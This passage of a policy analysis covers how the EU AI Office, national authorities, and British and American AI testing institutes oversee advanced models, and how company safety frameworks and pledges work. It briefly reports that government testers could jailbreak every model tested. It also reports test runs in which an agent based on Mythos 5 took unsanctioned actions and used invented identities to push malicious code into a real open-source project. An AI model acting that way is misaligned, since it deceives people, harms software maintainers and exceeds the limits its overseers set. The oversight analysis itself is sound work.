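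The office has also opened channels for information from sources other than the company under suspicion. Its whistleblower tool lets people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors and shareholders, report anonymously. The Commission listed this tool among its preparations for August 2026, but it had been running since November 2025, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Companies that build products on somebody else's model have had their own complaint channel since 31 July 2026, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

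Anyone else can use the general complaint tool, but it covers only AI systems that the office supervises directly, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains. A system here means a product such as a chatbot, not the model inside it. Complainants also have to identify themselves, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The researchers who exposed the RubyGems incident neither worked for OpenAI nor, as far as is known, built products on its models. They seem to have had no formal route for a complaint about how OpenAI tests its models, though they could still have written to the office, and they did go public. The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable of the three, because a developer's own staff are most likely to see a dangerous test result.

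### Counting the staff

Published figures for the AI Office's staff look contradictory because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | The whole AI Office, in six teams | Soares |
| Over 40 | The AI safety unit | Virkkunen's reply to Parliament, in Pisonero Hernández |
| 38 | The AI safety team | Soares |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates the most advanced models | The Next Web |
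| 34 | The regulation and compliance team | Soares |
| 38 more | Posts the Commission has proposed, subject to the 2027 budget | Soares |
| 160 | Staff recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | Pour Demain, in Christoph |

"Over 40", 38 and 36 are almost certainly counts of the same unit, made on different dates or by slightly different rules. The 38 proposed posts are separate from the 38 people already in the safety team.

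Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, wants 160 people just to supervise general-purpose models. The safety and compliance teams together have 72. Even if the budget funded all 38 new posts and every one went to these two teams, they would have 110 people, 50 fewer than Pour Demain's target.

By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The 72 people amount to about 2.7 for each signatory, but most signatories have only the lighter duties. If the safety team concentrated on eight large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X), its 38 people would provide nearly five for each. Commission guidance singles out four risks: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Dividing the team across these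 risks as well would leave a little over one specialist per company per risk.

One specialist per risk could read a company's safety reports and ask good questions about them, but probably could not also test the models, particularly as companies replace them every few months. The average also doesn't reflect staffing during an investigation. If the OpenAI and Anthropic cases took ten people each, 18 would remain for the other six companies, or three apiece. Counting only these eight companies underestimates the work, because it leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models are available in Europe too.

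The Next Web reports that five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May 2026 that the office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, has since added to those tasks by making the office the only supervisor of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI systems within very large online platforms.

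Money explains only part of the shortage. Transformer puts the office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million Britain's AI institute started with. Jobs advertised in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very little tax. That is good pay for a university, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Commission staff must also be EU citizens, which rules out many of the world's specialists, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two people left the office for the British institute.

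The office has nevertheless grown. It had a little over 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of that year. By July 2026 it had 145, a net gain of about 20 over a longer period. The post of lead scientific adviser, one of its most important, was still empty in autumn 2025, although applications had closed in December 2024. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, had taken it by August 2026.

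This record looks more like that of an institution being built slowly than one that exists for show. In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. An institution that only needed to hold conferences would have little need for such staff.

### The national authorities

For AI systems other than the ones the office supervises, enforcement falls to the member states. Each has to designate at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the organisations, known as notified bodies, that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market, and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. It also serves as the country's single point of contact. Both authorities depend more on a shared supply of specialists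 than on each other. But without notified bodies, a company that needs an outside assessment cannot get one, even if it is willing to comply.

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Marcelin found that seven months later, in March 2026, the Commission's list contained single points of contact for eight of the 27. The list may understate progress, because a government could have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission or been waiting for its parliament to pass a law. Even so, companies and citizens in the other 19 countries could not use the list to find out whom to contact, as intended.

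The current text of Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires governments to give their national authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. Each authority must have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Few people have all of this expertise, so even a small country needs a team. Governments must review these requirements every year and report to the Commission on their authorities' resources every two years.

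These provisions are more detailed than the GDPR's instruction to fund data protection authorities properly, which governments often followed half-heartedly, but they are hardly any tougher. When a report shows a shortage, Article 70 requires the Commission to pass it to the AI Board, which represents the member states, for discussion and possible recommendations. The governments that decide each authority's budget therefore also discuss whether it is large enough. The Commission can take a state that breaks EU law to court, but such cases usually take years.

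The missing authorities have mattered in practice since August 2026, when chatbots became required to tell people that they are talking to a machine. National authorities share responsibility for enforcing this rule and the Act's bans. If a small company builds a customer-service bot on another firm's model and does not disclose that it is a bot, the AI Office does not supervise it, so nobody does unless the member state has a working authority. Since 2 December the Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A national authority would usually handle such an app from a small developer, while the AI Office would handle a similar function on a very large platform.

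### The postponed high-risk rules

The heaviest duties on AI systems, as opposed to models, apply to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Under the original Act, most of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have delayed them until as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards and the arrangements for assessing systems were ready. The final version instead sets fixed dates, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. These dates are 16 months and a year later than originally planned, respectively.

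There is a reasonable case that the delay was orderly preparation. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate degree but does not define that degree. Technical standards are supposed to do so, and a company that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. Without those standards, and without notified bodies to carry out assessments, companies trying to comply would have had to guess what the law required, and authorities would have struggled to defend a fine in court. If the start date had passed without enforcement, companies might have learned to ignore the next one.

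Some of the work in the meantime also looks like preparation. Certain organisations will have to assess how high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights before using them. Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026, invited comments until mid-January and asked organisations to volunteer to test it. Legislators also did not change the powers over general-purpose models, and they used the same package to add the new ban on sexual images.

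Others see the package as a retreat. The Next Web describes it as a deal to "thin out" parts of the Act, made while American and Chinese developers were racing ahead and Europe had no industry-leading alternative. Governments also caused much of the unreadiness used to justify the delay. Nineteen were still missing from the Commission's list seven months after the deadline, and the EU then gave them more time. A government that expects another extension has little reason to hire inspectors now. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money on it, while those that had waited saved money, and both will remember this as December 2027 approaches.

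The two readings fit different parts of the Act. For general-purpose models, the evidence favours preparation, because the powers arrived on schedule and the Commission began to use them within weeks. For high-risk systems, missing standards were an obstacle, but a later date does not give any government a reason to create its authority sooner. The next reports on national resources are due by 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules apply. If they show that an authority still lacks specialists, its government will have little time to recruit them.

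## Access to models: government AI safety institutes

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, and a company that refuses risks a fine. Britain and the United States set up their testing bodies without that power. Both governments rely on developers to share models before release and to act on the testers' findings. Britain's AI Security Institute has learned a lot this way, but a developer can stop sharing, another government can press it to stop, and no law requires anyone to act on the results.

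### How a pre-release test works

A government test of a model starts from an agreement with its developer, usually a memorandum of understanding. These memoranda record intentions, and courts would not normally enforce them. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the American agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. The British AI Security Institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under wider memoranda between those companies and the government.

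The developer chooses which version of a nearly finished model to share with testers. The public version of a chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it mostly measures its safeguards. To find out what the model could do without them, testers need the developer's help to get a version with the filters switched off. In tests between 25 and 28 July 2026, the British institute gave models internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

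The developer also sets the launch date, which in practice determines how long the testers have. No British law guarantees them a minimum testing time. Since June 2026, the United States has asked for up to 30 days of access to certain models.

The test results go to the government and to the developer, which can fix faults before launch. The British institute also informs allied governments. The public learns less and has to wait longer. The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report covered more than 30 models and two years of testing, but it combined the results to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

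If the institute thought a model too dangerous to release, it could argue with the developer, warn ministers or publish its concerns, but neither it nor ministers could order a delay. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published in November, lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt a release among ten gaps in Britain's framework. The committee also concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

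### What Britain's institute has changed

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing. Its funding is considerably more than the €46.5 million that Transformer reported for the EU's AI Office, which also has a law to enforce. The institute's interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has recruited such people even though it pays less than companies do.

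Access has improved since the institute's first months. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was concerned before the 2024 general election by reports that the institute could not test some models before release, despite the promises companies made at the Bletchley summit. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the institute was getting early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

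There is reasonable evidence that the UK AI Security Institute's tests have improved safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites government accounts of dozens of vulnerabilities the institute found in pre-release tests. Narayan, quoted in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described testers working with developers to fix such faults before a system came into wide use. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, the institute's staff at first needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, but needed longer with later models. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

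These accounts give totals and trends but do not link specific faults to specific fixes, so it is hard to judge how much the companies would have fixed anyway. A company that wants to sell to banks and hospitals has its own reasons to make jailbreaks harder.

It is harder to document that an institute's testing changed a model's release than that it changed a safeguard. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to a limited group of organisations, which used it to look for security vulnerabilities, and released a public version with extra guardrails in June 2026. The British institute had worked with Anthropic on Mythos before deployment, as Narayan told MPs in May in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces. Nothing on the public record credits the institute with the decision to delay public release, though the timing is consistent with testers having persuaded the company to wait.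 Anthropic also had its own concerns about what the model could do to other people's software.

In the same exchange, Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said the institute's pre-release work had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. Narayan answered that the law had made a number of those images illegal. Both points are fair. A ban lets the authorities act after the harm, but Dodds was asking who could have stopped it beforehand. The institute could not have done so, however good its tests, because it can only advise.

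The July 2026 tests give some evidence of the institute's independence. Testers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute's own decision to allow internet access had made the incident possible. The findings were public by 6 August, nine days after the last run, although they embarrassed the institute and two companies whose goodwill it needs. One case doesn't prove that the institute never softens a result, but its dependence on companies did not stop it from publishing these findings.

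### Seventeen days in autumn

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

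The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This reason is plausible, because a model that is good at finding security flaws endangers whoever has not yet repaired them, and a government that gets the model first can repair its own systems first. A senior US official gave Politico a blunter reason: "they're American companies".

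On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says developers could again share models with Britain early without running afoul of the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. The September models were already on sale by the time of the reversal, so it came too late for a pre-release test.

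In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering its two strongest models to foreigners without a licence. Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. The American government could therefore use export law to control a model's release, although its own testing centre had no legal power to do so.

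A British right of access could not have overruled the White House in September, but it would have made the informal request easier for the companies to refuse, because complying would have been illegal. If the White House had used export controls instead, the companies would have faced two conflicting laws and would almost certainly have obeyed the American one. In practice, therefore, a British law would protect against reluctant companies and informal pressure but, like the EU's powers, it would not protect against a determined American government.

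### Britain's debate over a regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, made the main criticism of this system in a report on 13 July 2026. According to MLex's summary of the report, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the AI Security Institute has built world-class technical capacity but still depends on companies' cooperation, and its work is disconnected from regulatory action. Britain can therefore identify a risk without being able to prevent it.

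The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when somebody identifies a harm. Those powers would provide most of what is now missing for acting on a danger once it is detected. Britain has regulators for data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, but none is specifically responsible for a dangerous capability in a model that nobody has yet used.

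Narayan has since told Reuters that the government was prepared to consider regulating advanced models if voluntary safeguards no longer protected the public, according to an August round-up by the law firm TLT (2026). He defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation. In September a government spokesperson went slightly further, saying that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A week later, Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons committee that the full range of interventions remained under consideration.

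Narayan (2026) came closest to promising legislation in his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, when he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison fits AI awkwardly, because in 2026 Britain has more than a hundred inspectors but no law for them to apply.

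By December the government had moved away from legislation. It would first seek international agreement on safeguards, using its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, had rejected mandatory outside testing before release. He argued that Britain depends on American models and should avoid rules that make them harder to get.

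Reynolds's worry has some basis, since a company could more easily do without Britain than without the larger EU market. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's Code of Practice and still sell their models in the EU, even though its powers go well beyond a right to test. Britain could also limit the risk by asking only for access.

When the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, ministers told another Commons committee that AI-specific legislation was required. They promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. That plan aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary role without letting it compel anyone. As of November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that there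 was still no legislative framework for the safety of advanced AI.

### One American centre, three names

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. Donald Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI.

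After "safety" was dropped from its name, the centre continued to test American models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. Five large developers had therefore agreed to testing, including xAI, which Narayan did not name in July among the companies giving Britain early access.

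Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the centre's director lasted only days. Axios identified him as Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, and reported that he was pushed out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also served as acting director.

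The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. It has to cover the same models, and most of the companies that make them are in the United States.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for testing models. Participation is voluntary, and the order focuses on cyberattacks. National security agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack, and a model that exceeds a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks a participating developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", companies that run critical infrastructure and get it before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly asked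 for 90 days.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch an error. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation concedes that the extra step would take time.

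A classified threshold also complicates enforcement from the first step, because the rule itself is secret. Officials with clearance may know exactly what it is, but nobody else can tell whether the NSA should have covered a particular model and did not. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing the hacking tests would guide attackers and let developers train their models to do badly on them. Publishing how many models the NSA had reviewed and how many it had covered would be less dangerous.

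In August a White House official confirmed that the testing framework was complete. TLT reported that the administration did not intend to publish the framework's details and would classify many of its standards. It was still unclear how the government would define a frontier model, whether the framework covered models that anyone can download, and which agency would lead the reviews.

### Fewer reports and closer supervision

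A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials thought that, under the order, a new group would do work the centre already did. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

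A pause in publishing research can be harmless during a reorganisation, but the centre's had lasted five months when the Associated Press reported it in November. Members of Congress had asked for an explanation in August. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had publicly asked for the centre to receive more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want good public testing, but a developer also benefits when a government body can vouch for its models.

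The centre's independence weakened over the same period. Around April, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

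Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings awkward for the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen at once. The centre may now have a better chance of persuading the administration to delay a dangerous model, but outsiders can no longer tell whether it tried.

Congress could give the centre a firmer basis. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put it into law, under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew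 the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Twenty million dollars would double the centre's budget, to about a quarter of the British institute's.

A law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or let it decline. It would not stop the White House from supervising the staff or deciding what they publish, unless Congress included a duty to report. Obernolte is also working on a broader bill that would combine the centre's legal basis with a measure overriding many state AI laws. If the centre's future came to depend on that much more disputed measure, unanimous support for the centre itself might not be enough to secure it.

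### Britain and the United States side by side

The June order split American testing between two bodies, so the comparison has three columns.

| | British AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | Review under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a model | None | None | None; developers volunteer |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None in the order itself |
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | No public figure |
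| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, interim director | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press; acting director | Drawn from national security agencies |
| Publication | Regular technical reports; combined results for most models | Paused since June 2026 | Classified standards |
| Independence | Inside a ministry; publishes findings that embarrass developers | Inside the Commerce Department; staff also asked to report to the White House | NSA director sets the standard and applies it |

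The British institute has money, specialists and a record of finding faults, and ministers designed its work to stop at detection. The American centre looks under-resourced, and since June its public role has nearly disappeared, though it still works for other agencies.

Neither institute is fully independent of its government. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Her second role gives the institute a direct way to get its findings to the head of government, and the move to the White House might do the same for the American centre. The important difference so far is that the British institute still publishes its findings.

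### Whether asking gets more than ordering

Supporters of the voluntary system argue that a developer tells a trusted adviser things that it would hide from a regulator. The British institute says its access extends to companies' development approaches, and it helps them with decisions about safety. A company answering a legal demand, by contrast, hands over what the demand specifies, usually after lawyers have read it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns for this reason that turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator would endanger its standing as a trusted and independent technical body.

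Companies also benefit from giving governments access to their models. Government testers have national security information that developers lack, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon may need advice from people who know how such weapons work, and it cannot get that knowledge on the open market. This is a strong reason to expect the larger and more careful companies to keep cooperating.

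Anthropic's Mythos model offers a rough comparison. The British institute worked on it before release, while the EU's AI Office struggled to get access. Both bodies depended on the company's cooperation, because the EU's power to demand access did not begin until August 2026, so the case does not show that voluntary access works better than compulsory access. Britain probably did better because it had more specialists and closer relations with the company. Anthropic may also have been warier of an office that would soon be able to fine it, and if so, even the prospect of compulsion reduced cooperation. It is not possible to tell from this case how much each factor mattered.

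Developers may choose not to volunteer their models for testing, and the company with the weakest safeguards has the most to lose from a test. The Commons committee also noted that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers increasingly release models that anyone can download. Britain can test those models after release, but by then nobody can recall them.

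Finding more flaws makes models safer only if developers repair them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a voluntary institute is allowed to test three-quarters of models and, because developers are open with it, finds 60% of the dangerous flaws in those models, or 45% of all dangerous flaws (0.75 × 0.6). A regulator with legal powers tests every model but finds only 40% of the flaws, because companies tell it only what they must. If developers repair 70% of the flaws the institute reports, 31.5% of all flaws are repaired. The regulator can order repairs and gets them in 95% of cases, so 38% of all flaws are repaired. The voluntary system does better only if developers repair more than about 84% of the flaws the institute reports (0.38 ÷ 0.45).

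The argument depends on the proportion of the institute's serious findings that developers fixed before launch, and "dozens of vulnerabilities" does not give that proportion. The institute could publish it without naming any company.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal may avoid part of the Tony Blair Institute's objection, since a separate regulator could hold the powers and leave the AI Security Institute as an adviser. The difficulty is then how much the adviser should tell the regulator. Developers will treat the two as one body if every finding is shared, but the regulator needs some of the findings to avoid repeating the tests. A middle course would be to keep most findings confidential but require the AI Security Institute to report any serious danger that a developer had refused to fix, which would do little harm to careful companies.

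Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent evaluators, partly through Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which institutes and evaluators in other countries already use. That would spread skill in detection and survive another quarrel with Washington. It would not give anyone access to unreleased models, so it would work better as a complement to a right of access than as a replacement.

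## Self-imposed rules: AI companies' safety frameworks and pledges

Government testers can warn a developer that its model is dangerous, but the developer decides how to respond. The largest AI companies have published rules for making that decision. Anthropic adopted the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed, and companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must write one too. Most frameworks began as promises that nobody outside the company could enforce, though several American states have started to turn them into law.

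### How a framework is meant to bind

In its framework's rule on biological weapons, a company might describe an ability it considers dangerous, such as giving somebody with a basic science degree substantial help in making a known pathogen. It tests every new model for that ability. If a model has it, the company must put specified safeguards in place before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. A named executive decides whether the model has the ability and whether the safeguards are good enough. The framework also sets out how the company may change these rules.

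A company can weaken any of these parts without visibly breaking its policy. The threshold is the easiest to weaken, because the company can decide whether "substantial help" means saving an amateur a week or a year. A numerical threshold leaves less room for interpretation, but some remains. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example, is a doubling of the pace of progress, and its staff still have to decide how to measure progress and which earlier period to compare it with.

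Once a model scores close to the maximum on all of a company's tests, the tests no longer show whether it has crossed a threshold, and the company has to rely on judgement. Anthropic had reached this point with its tests of automated research by its February 2026 risk report, in which it assesses the dangers of its own models. Its decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. A sample of 16 is weak evidence of what staff at a large company think. If 17% of all staff thought the model could do the work, 16 people picked at random would still all answer no about one time in twenty (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

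In its original review of the same report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a no. It judged the evidence inadequate to support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests supported it and no one had publicly reported the model automating a field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its method would not have revealed an error.

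Safeguards can fail even after a company puts them in place. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap that it had not noticed for eleven months in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), the company then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Outsiders learned of the gap because Anthropic told them, and a company that never checked its classifiers would have had nothing to report.

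The people who apply a framework usually gain from a release. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, is also one of its founders. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep it to its public mission, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's share prospectus. Founders may well care more about safety than hired executives would, but if they make a mistake, nobody else inside the company is in a strong position to correct it.

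Finally, a company can rewrite its framework. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. They may sometimes be right to, since they wrote the first thresholds for models that did not yet exist. But a company that changes a rule just before breaking it has no violation on record, so outsiders need to read earlier versions of a framework as well as the current one.

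### Scoring the 2023 pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the 16 companies had done to meet these commitments.

The commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the pledge. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company protects children and whether it empowers its trust and safety teams. A company earned a point for an indicator only if it had published enough by 31 December 2024 to show that it had done what the pledge described. The scoring involved 480 judgements in total.

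OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would allow a thief to run it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. With three indicators per company, the average implies that the other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, earned about eight of the 48 possible points.

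Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published about themselves, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security might not disclose its measures, to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models. The 17% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well companies guard their weights. High scores may overstate performance, because a company could earn a point by describing a programme that worked badly. The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed what companies did, since OpenAI might have done most of this without signing.

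The pledge had no way to monitor what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilling them, fit each company's type of business, and allow the public to check. For example, they suggest that each company publish a report after six months describing what it has done.

### Policies that stop short of the engineers

Public documents contain little information about what happens when an engineer has to apply a policy. Horneber's 2025 review found some policies that nobody carried out and others that staff carried out to no effect. Horneber assigns much of the responsibility to the people who build AI systems. Some act as "institutional entrepreneurs", who push for responsible practices and work out how to fit them into the job. Others act as custodians of existing ways of working, and the new policy stalls. Practice can therefore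 vary from team to team even when a company has a sincere chief executive and a good policy, much as Crilly and colleagues found in companies that were muddling through.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies, published up to August 2025, of people doing responsible AI work. It finds that practitioners know more about the risks of AI than they did in 2019, companies have made the work more professional and routine, and more teams use guidelines and software tools. But many practitioners lack training and support from their organisations, and the tools often don't suit the particular product or stage of development. Teams that consult users or outside experts often struggle to do so meaningfully.

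In the review, 106 studies used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, while only nine included any from Asia. People who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the studies may overstate how widespread it is. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but also have a stake in its reputation. Few of the studies can have covered safety frameworks, because companies only began writing them in late 2023.

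Most of these obstacles point to a lack of resources rather than deliberate fakery. An engineer without training or time will do the work badly even if everyone means well. Deng and colleagues want regulators to favour rules that teams can put into practice, with accountability for results rather than procedure. They also argue that regulators can use the prospect of a law to make companies build capacity before it takes effect.

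### The threshold that Anthropic nearly met, then met

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a framework under strain, largely because it has given outsiders access. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes why that factor matters under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the policy's threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly responsible.

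Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report that was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

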